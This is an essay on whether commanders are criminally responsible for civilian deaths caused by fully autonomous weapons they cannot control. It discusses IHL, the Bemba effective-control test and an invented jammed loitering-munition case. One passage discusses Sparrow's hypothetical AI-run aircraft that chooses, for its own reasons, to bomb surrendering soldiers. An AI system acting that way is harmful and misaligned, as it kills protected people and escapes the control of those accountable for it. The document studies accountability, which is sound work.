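# Commanders' responsibility for fully autonomous weapons they cannot effectively control

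## Background: commanders, autonomous weapons and how the law assigns blame

A commander who orders an attack answers for it under two bodies of law. International humanitarian law (IHL), which consists chiefly of the 1949 Geneva Conventions, their 1977 Additional Protocols and customary rules, governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. International criminal law makes some violations of those rules crimes for which a court can punish an individual. Both developed around people who aim weapons at targets they have chosen. Autonomous weapons select their own targets after a human has activated them, so the commander's order is less closely tied to what they hit. When such a weapon unlawfully kills civilians, the commander may argue that nobody could control it and that someone else, or no one, is therefore to blame. The strength of that argument depends on which rule the prosecutor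 invokes and what "control" means in that rule.

### What makes a weapon fully autonomous

States have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons in international forums, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress. The working definitions share a core, however. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines them as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention once a person has activated the weapon. Sensor data triggers the strike when it matches a "target profile", a general description such as the shape, radar signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. A missile that locks on to a target its operator has already picked falls outside the definition.

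Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) explain in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that this matters for blame because the user may not know, when activating the weapon, exactly what it will strike, where or when.

Autonomous weapons differ in how much a human can still do after activating them. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) uses a common three-step scale. With a semi-autonomous weapon, software may navigate or suggest targets, but a person decides whether to fire. A supervised weapon can attack by itself while a person watches and can override it. A fully autonomous weapon finds and attacks targets on its own. When a commander pleads lack of control, the relevant sense of "fully autonomous" is the strict one, in which the activated weapon selects and attacks targets without further human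 action and no human supervises it or can reliably stop it.

American usage is looser. The US directive of 2012, as quoted at the time by FAS (the Federation of American Scientists), called a weapon autonomous if it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". That wording includes supervised weapons, because a weapon that can act without an operator meets it even when an operator is there to intervene. The American wording is not a settled definition, since the Pentagon reissued the directive in 2023 and, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered another update within 90 days. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* complains that people routinely conflate the categories.

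One reason for the confusion is that the same weapon can move from one category to another in flight. A loitering munition is an armed drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. With a working radio link and an attentive operator (the person who activates or monitors the weapon on the commander's orders), it may count as supervised. If the enemy jams the link and the munition keeps searching for targets, it has become fully autonomous in the strict sense, even though its software hasn't changed. Military planners can foresee this. The 2012 directive listed "communications degradation" among the causes of failure, and Bo and colleagues point out that some autonomous weapons can operate where communications are down.

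### What armed forces use now

Most autonomous weapons in service are used within narrow limits. The ICRC (2025) found that armed forces generally use them against radars, warships and incoming missiles. Many are fixed in place, and almost all have a human operator who supervises them in real time and can intervene. Typical examples are the rapid-fire systems that shoot down incoming projectiles. Mines are crude but also meet the definition, and armies have used them with far less restraint. The ICRC also saw the limits on other autonomous weapons loosening, with more kinds of target, more offensive uses and work on swarms, and the ICRC (2026) repeated the warning.

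The best-documented recent deaths were in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, where a Russian drone killed three civilians near a petrol station on 6 July 2026. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises New York Times reporting, explains why Ukrainian investigators think the drone was autonomous. It was one of about six drones that transmitted no radio signals. They had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and carried small Nvidia computers whose unencrypted memory held terrain images and target-recognition code. Operators are thought to have programmed the flight to the petrol station and left the final choice of target there to the drone. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that the software looked for propane tanks, but the drone failed to get round a building and exploded short of them.

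This evidence is fairly strong on the technology, although it comes from one side in the war and the Times did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three. It is weaker as a test of the commander's plea, because a person chose the petrol station, and if that target was unlawful, the fault arose before the software did anything.

Ukraine is testing such weapons too. *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищив український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026) reports on a New Scientist interview in which a Ukrainian drone developer describes an experiment near Bakhmut about two years earlier. The account, which rests on the developer's word, is that drones lost contact with their operators on entering an assigned area, searched it and struck targets they had found themselves.

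ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026), a republished Associated Press story from August, reports that the two organisations had not confirmed any battlefield use of autonomous weapons. This is hard to reconcile with the ICRC's own paper, which lists several types already in service, unless the story refers only to the newest, least supervised kind. If so, fully autonomous weapons in the strict sense have probably killed people, but rarely, and mostly in what both armies treat as trials.

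### An invented case

No court has ruled on the Zaporizhzhia strike, and too many of its facts are still uncertain to base a legal argument on it, so the following case is invented.

A brigade commander orders the release of 40 loitering munitions to hunt armoured vehicles in a 6 km by 6 km area. Jamming cuts the link, so nobody can recall them. One munition hits a minibus and kills nine civilians. Tests had put the chance of a wrong target at 2% per engagement.

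The two per cent chance of attacking a wrong target applies to each engagement. If all 40 munitions attack something, the expected number of wrong targets is 40 × 0.02, or 0.8. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong target is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%.

The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful. Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre's point that a software flaw in one weapon is probably in every identical copy. When errors cluster, an operation with no wrong strikes becomes more likely, but so does one with several at once. The 2% may also be too low, since jamming, deception and unfamiliar environments make weapons less reliable in war than on a test range.

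Armoured vehicles are military objectives "by nature", so a tank does not stop being one between the order and the strike. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contrasts such objects with a civilian bus that soldiers use for a while and that returns to purely civilian use before the weapon arrives. A commander who sends autonomous munitions after buses risks both this change of status and misidentification. The brigade commander avoided the first risk by targeting armoured vehicles, but the munition still misidentified its target.

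### Breach, war crime and accident

Civilian deaths do not by themselves prove that anyone broke the law. The principle of distinction in international humanitarian law (IHL) requires attackers to direct their operations only against military objectives. It also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those using a weapon that the attackers cannot direct at a specific military objective. Proportionality forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. This test depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, so a terrible result alone does not make an attack disproportionate. The principle of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify targets and minimize civilian harm.

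Violating any of these rules breaches IHL. War crimes are the serious violations for which individuals bear criminal liability. Bo and colleagues give the examples of using an autonomous weapon with intent to attack protected people, or knowing that it will cause excessive civilian harm. They also observe that international law has not made neglecting precautions a crime in itself. An officer can therefore breach IHL, and kill people as a result, without committing a war crime.

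The minibus strike could fall into any of these categories, and the wreck would look the same in each case. If the commander knew that civilian minibuses were crossing the area and wanted them hit, the strike was a war crime. If nobody looked at the reports on file of an evacuation route through the area, the brigade probably breached the duty of precautions, and whether anyone committed a crime is open to argument. If the staff checked everything they could and had good reason to think the area was empty, but a driver took a wrong turn in front of a faulty sensor, the strike may have been an accident that broke no rule.

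Lawyers disagree about when a mistaken strike on civilians breaks the law. Some read the ban on making civilians "the object of attack" as covering only deliberate attacks on them, so a mistaken strike does not violate it. Others answer that an attacker who is reckless or indifferent about whether a target is civilian may still violate the separate ban on indiscriminate attacks.

States also differ on how the law treats malfunctions. Switzerland argued in 2017 that states remain legally responsible for unlawful acts and the resulting harm, including when a malfunction is the cause. The United States told the UN expert group on these weapons in 2021 that unintended harm to civilians from an accident or equipment malfunction "is not a violation of IHL as such". These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Switzerland was addressing who is responsible for an unlawful act, while the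 United States was addressing whether an unlawful act had occurred.

Error rates alone do not determine whether a weapon is lawful either. Bo and colleagues ask whether a weapon that fails to identify its target 5% of the time is indiscriminate, and conclude that nobody can fully answer in the abstract, because it depends on the circumstances and on how comparable weapons perform. The law sets no threshold for judging the brigade commander's 2% error rate.

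### Who answers: the commander by two routes, and the state

A prosecutor can charge a commander in two ways. The direct route treats the attack as the commander's own, because the commander ordered it or decided on it. Gaeta argues that the physical act in an unlawful attack always belongs to the weapon's user, whether operator or commander, even when a malfunction directs the weapon at a target nobody intended. The ICRC similarly holds that a human always decides to launch the weapon, even though people talk of the machine's "decision". Most of the dispute over the direct route has concerned the mental element, meaning the intent, knowledge or other state of mind that the crime requires.

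The other route is superior responsibility, also called command responsibility. It holds commanders liable for an omission, the failure to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates, and requires, among other things, "effective control" over those subordinates. This control is a relation between people, which is different from the ability to direct, limit or stop a munition, and using the same word for both causes confusion. The Lieber Institute essay first says that command responsibility fails for autonomous weapons because it presupposes effective control over subordinates, but later recommends it as a key mechanism, describing it as liability for "a system under their control". In the invented case, the soldiers who launched the munitions may have committed no crime. If so, the commander cannot be held liable by this route, whatever harm the munitions did.

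State responsibility is separate from both. It arises when conduct attributable to the state breaches international law, and it can bring a duty to make full reparation but no prison sentence. It does not require the commander to be convicted, so an acquittal of the brigade commander would leave open whether the state owes anything to the families of the nine.

### What kind of plea "I had no control" is

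Criminal lawyers distinguish several ways of answering a charge. A defendant who pleads a justification, such as self-defence, claims that the conduct was permissible in the circumstances. A defendant who pleads an excuse concedes that the conduct was wrong but denies deserving blame for it, as when a soldier forced at gunpoint to take part in a crime pleads duress. A defendant may also deny that the prosecution has proved every element of the crime. Someone who takes a stranger's coat, believing it to be her own, needs no excuse because she did not intend to take another's property and so did not commit theft.

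Lack of control is a poor justification, because an attack does not become more acceptable when nobody could stop it. Lack of control can, however, serve as either of the other two pleas.

When lack of control is used to deny an element of the crime, the argument depends on the charge. A commander charged with superior responsibility denies having had effective control over the wrongdoer. A commander charged over their own attack usually disputes the mental element, arguing that they meant to destroy armoured vehicles, could not know which vehicle any munition would select, and so neither intended nor knew that it would strike civilians.

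A commander who pleads lack of control as an excuse concedes more to the prosecution. They accept that the attack was wrongful but ask the court not to blame them, because they could do nothing about it once the link had gone. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, does not list this excuse among its "grounds for excluding criminal responsibility". The nearest entry covers mental illness that destroys a person's capacity to control their own conduct, not loss of control over a drone. Judges may consider grounds outside the list, but the commander would be asking them to accept a new one.

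The choice of plea affects other people's liability. If the brigade commander lacked the required intent and nobody else committed a crime, there was no war crime, so the general one level up cannot be guilty of failing to punish one. An excuse clears only the person who has it. The attack is still wrongful, and in many legal systems that distinguish excuses from other defences, a person who knowingly helped with it can still be guilty.

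A court can also ask how the accused came to need an excuse. The Rome Statute does not let intoxication excuse people who drank voluntarily while knowing, or disregarding the risk, that they were likely to commit a crime in that state. A prosecutor could make a similar argument against a commander who released munitions into an area where jamming was likely. It is harder to answer a denial of intent this way, because carelessness at launch does not become an intent to kill civilians when the minibus appears. The prosecutor must either show that the commander already had the required state of mind when giving the order, or find a crime that requires less than intent.

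## The argument that commanders should be excused

The case for excusing the commander begins with an ordinary idea about blame: people answer for harm that they could have prevented and could have seen coming. Devitt (2022), who writes about soldiers working with AI systems, holds that a person deserves blame only if they knew the situation they were deciding in, could intervene and were free to decide. Applied to a commander, the argument runs like this:

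1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they could control whether it happened and could foresee it.
2. The control and foresight that count are those they had at the moment of the attack.
3. At that moment, the commander of a fully autonomous weapon has neither.
4. So the commander is not to blame for what the weapon then does.

Premise 2 is easy to miss, but the argument fails without it, because commanders have a great deal of control before launch. They pick the area and the hour, and they can call the operation off. Premise 1 makes the argument easier to establish than it looks, because if blame requires both control and foresight, lacking either one is enough to excuse a commander.

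### How commanders lose control

Speed is the simplest cause of a commander's loss of control. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, predicted that in some kinds of combat, especially in the air, there would often be less time for a decision than a human needs to make one. A supervisor may then have an abort button but too little time to press it. But losing control in this way doesn't stop anyone from predicting what the weapon will do. A ship's crew may be too slow to countermand a gun that fires at an incoming missile, yet they know before they switch it on that it will shoot at fast objects closing on the ship.

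Much the same applies when communications are cut. Sparrow called the link between weapon and overseer an obvious weak point, vulnerable to jamming, difficult terrain and atmospheric interference, and a likely early target for the enemy. Once the link is lost, nobody can recall the weapon or see what its sensors are detecting. But the loss doesn't change what the commander knew before launch about the weapon's error rate and the enemy's jammers. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, adds that people often cite the ability to operate without a link as an advantage of these weapons. It is hard to call a loss of contact a misfortune if the army chose the weapon because it could fight without contact.

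Opaque machine learning makes a weapon's behaviour harder to foresee. Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, points out that when a weapon relies on artificial neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules, even its designers may not be able to tell why it acted as it did. Testers also cannot try out every situation it might meet. They can measure how often it goes wrong, but they cannot predict which minibus, in which light, it will mistake for an armoured vehicle. Opacity does not take away control, since an operator with a working link and enough time can abort an attack without understanding why the weapon began it.

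The behaviour of a weapon that keeps learning in service is harder to foresee, because old test results may no longer describe it. Scherer (2016), in *Who's to Blame (Part 5)*, imagines a weapon that has fought in the Caucasus and then joins a squad in Sana'a with orders to strike sniper nests. It mistakes a house for a nest because snipers in the Caucasus often used houses with similar features, and it kills ten civilians. Soldiers who knew the street would have known that glare from a glass building made the house a poor place for a sniper. The officers had all given similar orders before without trouble. Scherer argues that to foresee the mistake, they would have needed training on that model of weapon and also knowledge of what this particular weapon had learned, which is not needed to fire a howitzer. This is the strongest argument that a commander could not have foreseen the harm, although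 an army can avoid the problem by freezing the software before it issues the weapon.

Swarms, groups of weapons that coordinate with one another, can prevent both conditions from being met. One person cannot follow dozens of simultaneous attacks, and the group's behaviour depends on interactions that tests of single units don't reveal. Crootof illustrates such interactions in complex systems generally with the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms reacting to one another helped send the US stock market plunging within about half an hour. The 40 munitions in the invented minibus case do not coordinate, so they are not a swarm.

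Most of these causes remove either control or foresight, and only a swarm or a combination of causes removes both. In the minibus case, jamming ended the commander's control, but the commander could still foresee that at least one wrong strike was a real possibility, given a 2% error rate and 40 munitions. The commander could not foresee that this particular minibus would be hit. If premise 3 is about foresight of the particular victim, it is true of this commander, but premise 1 becomes implausible. Someone who fires into a crowd with their eyes shut can't foresee whom they will hit either, and nobody would excuse them.

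### Sparrow's killer robots

Sparrow gives the best-known philosophical version of the argument, using a different case from the minibus strike. An aircraft run by a sophisticated AI bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or mistaken them for anyone else. It has reasons for bombing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow asks who should be tried for the war crime.

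He rules out the programmers if they warned the buyers that the system might attack the wrong targets, or if it has learned to make choices they could not predict. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. He rules out the machine because punishment makes sense only for something that can suffer, and he doubts that machines ever will be able to.

Sparrow finds the commander a more natural candidate for responsibility. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that shells will land off target and remains responsible if they do. Sparrow grants that the same may be true of an autonomous weapon if "autonomous" means only that nobody can fully predict what it will do. But these weapons are meant to choose their own targets, and choose them well. If the machine really chooses, the commander's orders influence its actions but do not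 determine them. Sparrow argues that at some point it becomes unfair to blame the commander for the machine's choice.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Children make enough of their own decisions that the adults who send them into battle do not control them, but they understand too little of what killing means to be responsible for it themselves. When a child army kills civilians, Sparrow says, nobody is responsible for the deaths. He does not think unpredictability is the root of the problem, since a child assassin might kill a particular person more reliably than a bomb dropped from a great height. Machines could likewise be too independent for their commanders to be responsible for what they do, but not developed enough to be responsible themselves. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when someone has suffered a serious wrong and no person can fairly be held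 responsible for it.

Sparrow concludes that deploying fully autonomous weapons is unethical. He thinks fighting justly requires that someone can be held responsible for each death, and that an army which ignores this requirement treats its enemies like vermin. An army that deploys these weapons must either hold no one responsible for the deaths or punish an officer for something the officer could not control, and he considers both unjust.

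This argument does less to excuse the brigade commander than it might seem, because Sparrow writes that existing autonomous weapons are still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. A munition that compares shapes with a target profile is much more like an artillery shell than like a child, so on Sparrow's account the commander who released 40 of them remains responsible for the decision to fire.

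### The legal versions

Sparrow's argument is an excuse in the strict sense, because Sparrow accepts that the surrendering soldiers were wronged. The legal versions are mostly claims that the prosecution cannot prove a crime. Human Rights Watch argues that commanders would be directly liable only if they deployed the weapon intending to commit a crime. It argues that superior responsibility fails too, because a machine lacks the mental state a crime requires and so commits no crime for the commander to prevent or punish. It adds that the commander may not know what the machine is about to do and may lack the "effective control" that the doctrine requires. A court can convict a human soldier who murders a civilian even if the commander knew nothing, but when a machine kills the civilian, there is no soldier to convict.

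In its report, Human Rights Watch says it would be unjust to hold commanders liable for acts they could not prevent or punish because they genuinely did not know of them. It concedes in a footnote that a commander can always prevent the crime by not deploying the weapon, but argues that holding it back when no crime was foreseeable would defeat the purpose of having it. Both arguments depend on foresight, and the one in the footnote does not excuse a commander who could foresee the harm.

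How much a commander can foresee depends partly on what they have learned from earlier failures. Human Rights Watch asks whether one robot's past unlawful act gives notice of the risk only for that robot or for every robot of the same model. On the facts, it is fairly clear that the risk extends to the whole model, because identical copies probably share the same software flaws. Once a munition has misidentified a minibus, a commander who releases the same munitions against the same kind of target can much less plausibly claim to be surprised when it happens again.

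Crootof thinks it is easy to blame someone who programs a weapon to commit a war crime, or who recklessly deploys in a city a weapon that cannot tell lawful from unlawful targets. The hard case is one in which nobody acts intentionally or recklessly, but the weapon still does something that would look like a war crime if a person had done it. Crootof expects such accidents eventually, because complex systems fail even in industries that take safety seriously, and in war an enemy is trying to make them fail. She argues that no one is criminally liable in the hard case under existing law, and that no one should be.

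Crootof objects on grounds of fairness to proposals to close this gap by punishing negligence. She gives two main reasons. The first is that lethal accidents are common in war, so if negligence were enough for a conviction, "every commander would be a war criminal" and the label would lose its force. This is a serious worry about international criminal law, but it has little bearing on what a particular careless commander deserves. The second is moral: she thinks it unjust to convict a person for something that a weapon did on its own and that nobody could have predicted. This is persuasive for truly unpredictable actions, but Crootof defines negligence as taking too few precautions against a risk that a reasonable person would have foreseen. Her second reason therefore does not protect a commander whom a court convicts of negligence on that definition.

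Lawyers still use Crootof's argument. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) cites her for the point that more complex weapons behave less predictably, and argues that this makes it especially hard to prove the intent, knowledge or recklessness that legal responsibility requires.

These writers all see the lack of a defendant as a problem that must be fixed, and none wants courts to be lenient with commanders as a matter of policy. Human Rights Watch asks states to ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. Scherer wants new or heavily amended rules on command responsibility. Crootof accepts the argument for excusing commanders but thinks a successful ban is unlikely and possibly harmful, and would hold states responsible for the damage instead.

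A commander who uses the argument in court is therefore relying on only half of it. The other half, at least in Sparrow's version, counts against the commander, because if Sparrow is right, it was wrong to send the weapon into action at all. The commander can accept this and still ask to be excused, since an excuse concedes the wrong, but can no longer say that the wrong began with the machine. The commander's best answer is that the state chose to buy and field the weapon, and that a brigade commander fights with what the army issues.

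### Replies to Sparrow

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the child-soldier analogy against him. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group that operated in Uganda and neighbouring countries, abducted children and sent them out to kill. Simpson and Müller hold that the group's leader, Joseph Kony, and the adult lieutenants who armed the children were clearly responsible. They argue that it is negligent to give a dangerous tool to someone who is not competent to use it, just as it is negligent to give a learner driver the keys and stay at home. This argument challenges premise 2, the claim that only control and foresight at the moment of the attack count, because Kony was at fault for what he did beforehand.

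Simpson and Müller accept that responsibility gaps exist elsewhere. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys murdered James Bulger, a British toddler. Simpson and Müller hold that nobody was fully responsible for the death if the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen anything like it. Neither the parents nor Kony controlled the children at the moment they killed, but Kony could foresee what would happen. Together, the two cases suggest that foresight matters more than control at that moment.

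Other replies apply the same reasoning to adults' decisions. Himmelreich treats control separately from foresight and limits his claim to commanders who have a real choice between deploying the weapon, with the risks that brings, and not deploying it. Wood (2024) holds that in almost all cases some human is plainly responsible for the decision to deploy and for everything that follows from it. This also denies premise 2, but "everything" goes too far, because it would make a commander responsible for consequences no one could have predicted.

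The artillery comparison, which Sparrow raises but rejects for more advanced machines, also counts against premise 3, the claim that the commander has no foresight. An officer who knows that some shells will stray has foreseen the risk and accepted it. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) similarly describes the dilemmas of military AI in general as an intensification of a long trend, from artillery through strategic bombing to precision weapons, that has distanced those who use force from those it harms. Sparrow objected that a weapon sold as smart should not be treated like a shell. This objection seems weak where the weapon has a measured error rate, because a commander who has read the test results knows roughly how often it fails.

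Another reply is that there is no single chooser to look for. Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command constrains autonomy and distributes responsibility across its levels, so that a weapon's creators and its civilian and military superiors can all be held responsible for what it does. This challenges premise 3 on control, because the organisation limits what the weapon can do even if nobody steers it during the attack.

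In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman uses a crime from the Iraq war to support the idea of shared responsibility. An American soldier, Steven Green, and others in his platoon raped a 14-year-old girl and murdered her and her family. Green had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis, but his superiors kept him on duty. Schieman argues that they share the blame with Green, although none of them was there. The example is a good objection to premise 2. It gives weaker support to the general claim about autonomous weapons, because Green's superiors had clear warnings and a commander using such a weapon may have none.

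Shared responsibility also weakens the case against the commander. If the designer, the general who approved the weapon and the brigade commander each contributed a little, then even if somebody is to blame for the minibus, it may not follow that the commander is to blame for much of it.

Simpson and Müller allow the commander one more possible excuse. Engineers build a bridge to a required standard of reliability, which Simpson and Müller call a tolerance level. If the bridge meets the standard but falls in a flood that comes once in 300 years, there may be nobody at fault. Likewise, a drug company may be responsible for a rare side effect without deserving blame, as long as the side effect stays within an acceptable rate. By the same reasoning, some wrongful deaths caused by a well-tested weapon could be nobody's fault. This argument is compatible with premise 1 and supports a narrower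 but defensible excuse, which would cover a commander who used a weapon that met a properly set standard, in the conditions it was meant for. The brigade commander's 2% describes how the munition performed in tests. Nobody had decided that this rate was acceptable where civilians might be on the road, so as it stands it does not qualify as such a standard.

### The operator's stronger plea

The replies that move blame back to the decision to deploy leave the operator's excuse largely intact, because the operator did not make that decision. An operator assigned to watch a system too fast to correct has not picked the weapon, the area or the targets. The two also differ on Devitt's conditions for blame, since the commander could study the reports and cancel the operation before giving the order, while the operator may have a screen that gives little warning, a second to intervene and an order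 to carry on.

Yet operators often get the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares them to the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver, except that the operator protects the reputation of the technology. One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve had stuck open, and no gauge in the control room showed the level of cooling water directly. The operators inferred from other readings that there was too much water and shut off pumps that the reactor needed. Less than two weeks later, a newspaper ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Managers had ignored repeated problems with the filter whose blockage started the accident, but the press focused on the people in the control room.

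Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Crootof recounts that the stall alarm was silent while the stall was beyond the range it could register, and sounded whenever the pilot took the right steps to correct the stall. The alarm in effect indicated that those steps were making things worse.

These case studies establish that being the last human near the controls is poor evidence of having had control. They don't prove that the operators were blameless, since those at Three Mile Island did shut off the pumps. Because the accidents were civilian, they also can't show how often armed forces treat their operators this way. Devitt expects the same pattern in war and calls the people at risk "cooked apples", good soldiers whom their own organisation has put in an impossible position and whom the public will want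 to punish when civilians die.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence points against it, complicates the operator's claim to be excused. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose display turns sensor data into icons marking aircraft as friend or foe, and asks whether we can hold the pilot responsible if an icon is wrong. A pilot who had two seconds and no other information has an excellent excuse, but one who had a minute and a radio message contradicting the icon has a weaker one, because they could have checked. Even then, whoever trained the pilot to trust the display may be partly at fault.

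Operators can resist a machine when they know enough to doubt it and have time to act on that doubt. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer, judged a satellite warning of incoming American missiles to be false. He had been taught to expect hundreds of missiles in a first strike, the system reported only a handful, and he knew that it was new. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* argues that if he had passed the warning on and nuclear war had followed, the blame would have belonged to the leaders who had adopted and authorised the policy of retaliation. Operators can hardly do what Petrov did if commanders deprive them of the knowledge and time he had.

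In the minibus case, the operators' link had failed, so they have a good defence against any charge that they failed to stop the attack. Their defence would be weaker if they had seen the report of the evacuation route and launched without telling anyone. The commander cannot use the same defence, having decided how many munitions to release and what to do if the link failed. Nor can a commander avoid responsibility by blaming a supervisor who had no real chance to intervene. Human Rights Watch classifies a weapon with such limited supervision as fully autonomous.

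## The effective control test for commanders and their subordinates

Human Rights Watch borrows the term "effective control" from superior responsibility when it argues that a commander may lack such control over a fully autonomous weapon. Lack of effective control over the wrongdoers is a complete defence to a charge of failing to prevent or punish their crimes. But the rule concerns control over people, and it is doubtful that a commander accused over a munition needs this defence.

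### The elements of superior responsibility

States first wrote the doctrine into a treaty in 1977, in Additional Protocol I. Under Article 86, a subordinate's breach does not absolve superiors of responsibility if they knew, or had information that should have led them to conclude, that it was happening or about to happen, and did not take all feasible measures within their power to prevent or repress it. The ICRC's *Command responsibility and failure to act* summarises Article 87 as requiring commanders to prevent grave breaches by their subordinates and, where necessary, to suppress them and report them to the competent authorities. These duties are wider than a commander's criminal liability, as The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of commanders* points out.

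Article 28 of the Rome Statute deals with the criminal side. In its judgment on Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician with his own army, a trial chamber of the International Criminal Court (2016) divided the rule for military commanders into six elements:

1. Forces committed crimes within the court's jurisdiction.
2. The accused was a military commander or effectively acted as one.
3. The accused had effective command and control, or effective authority and control, over those forces.
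4. The accused knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that the forces were committing or about to commit the crimes.
5. The accused failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within their power to prevent or repress the crimes, or to submit the matter to the competent authorities.
6. The crimes resulted from the accused's failure to control the forces properly.

Judges may infer knowledge from the circumstances, but only if no other conclusion is reasonable. The meaning of "should have known" is less settled. The tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda asked whether a superior had "reason to know", meaning that some available information put the superior on notice. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, hold that Article 28 goes further because it requires commanders to seek out information, and so makes them liable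 for negligence. The judges in the Bemba trial found that Bemba had actually known of the crimes, and they left the question open.

Under either standard, the commander's knowledge must concern crimes by the forces. Suppose the brigade in the minibus case had reports of an evacuation route on file. The reports would have given the commander reason to think that civilians might be in the area, but not that anyone in the brigade was about to commit a crime.

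Judges have disagreed about the sixth element, causation, partly because a failure to punish comes after the crime and cannot have caused it. Buchan and Tsagourias report that some judges in the Bemba case thought it was enough that the crimes would very probably not have happened if Bemba had done his duty, while others saw no need for a causal link at all.

### From Yamashita to Bemba

Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded the Japanese army in the Philippines in the last year of the Second World War, when Japanese troops murdered and raped large numbers of civilians there. In 1945 an American military commission convicted him of failing to prevent the atrocities, without finding that he had ordered them. Justice in Conflict calls the reasoning a turning point. Yamashita argued that the American advance had wrecked his communications, so he neither knew what his troops were doing nor could stop them.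 A commander whose link to a munition has failed could offer a similar defence. The US Supreme Court let the conviction stand in 1946 without reviewing the evidence, and the US Army hanged him. Justice Frank Murphy objected in his dissent that American forces had done their best to destroy Yamashita's control over his troops, and that the commission had then condemned him for not having it.

Later courts required the prosecution to prove control. The leading case concerned Čelebići, a prison camp in Bosnia where Bosnian Muslim and Croat forces held Serb detainees in 1992. In 1998 the Yugoslavia tribunal held that a superior must have had the "material ability" to prevent and punish the crimes, so actual power counts for more than rank. The judges convicted Zdravko Mucić as the camp's de facto commander without requiring proof that he had been formally appointed. They acquitted Zejnil Delalić,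 who was influential in the area but had no such power over the camp.

Bemba was commander-in-chief of the troops of the Mouvement de libération du Congo (MLC). He sent them into the neighbouring Central African Republic in October 2002 to support its president, and over the next five months they murdered, raped and pillaged. The prosecutor originally relied on a theory other than superior responsibility, but the legal scholar McDermott recounts that the pre-trial judges asked the prosecutor to consider whether superior responsibility would suit the case better. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, says that prosecutors often fall back on the doctrine when they can't prove a leader's direct involvement, which may be why lawyers turn to it when a machine has killed someone.

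When the International Criminal Court's trial judges convicted Bemba in 2016, they defined effective control as the material ability to prevent or repress the crimes or to submit the matter to the competent authorities. Substantial influence over the troops is not enough, but control need not be exclusive, so two commanders can both have it over the same unit. The judges took ten indicators of control from earlier cases and described them as matters of evidence more than of law. They also said control may be missing if another authority has exclusive power over the forces, the forces ignore the accused's orders, or the chain of command is weak or malfunctioning.

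### The ten indicators and the 40 munitions

The table applies the ten indicators to the brigade commander's relationship with the crew who launched the munitions, and then to the munitions themselves after the enemy jammed the link.

| Indicator | The launch crew | The 40 munitions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Official position and actual tasks | The commander outranks the crew and directs its work | Munitions have no rank, but the commander decides on their use |
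| 2. Power to issue orders, including orders to fight | Yes | Before launch, through settings such as the search area; none after the jamming |
| 3. Ability to secure compliance with orders | Yes, through supervision and discipline | Testing before launch; no checks or corrections after the jamming |
| 4. Power to reassign units or change the command structure | Yes, within the brigade | Can transfer munitions to another unit, as with any equipment |
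| 5. Power to promote, replace, remove or discipline members, and to start investigations | Yes, or can refer the matter upwards | Can replace munitions and investigate faults, but not promote or discipline them |
| 6. Authority to send forces into combat and withdraw them | Yes | Could send them, but not recall them after the jamming |
| 7. Independent access to, and control over, means of war such as weapons and communications | Yes | The munitions are the weapons |
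| 8. Control over finances | Probably little | Irrelevant |
| 9. Capacity to represent the group in negotiations | Probably little | Irrelevant |
| 10. Representing the group's ideology, with a public profile | Little bearing on a regular brigade | Meaningless |

The commander clearly had effective control over the crew. The last three indicators matter little here because they apply more to the leader of an armed movement, such as Bemba, than to an officer in a regular army.

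Whether the commander had effective control over the munitions depends on the time considered. Before launch, the commander could set their targets and search area or decide not to launch them. Once the link was lost, the commander could do nothing to any of them. Buchan and Tsagourias cite a pre-trial decision in the Bemba case under which a superior who had already lost effective control by the time the crimes were imminent is not liable for them. If the jamming began well before the munition found the minibus, the commander's control at launch came too early to satisfy the test.

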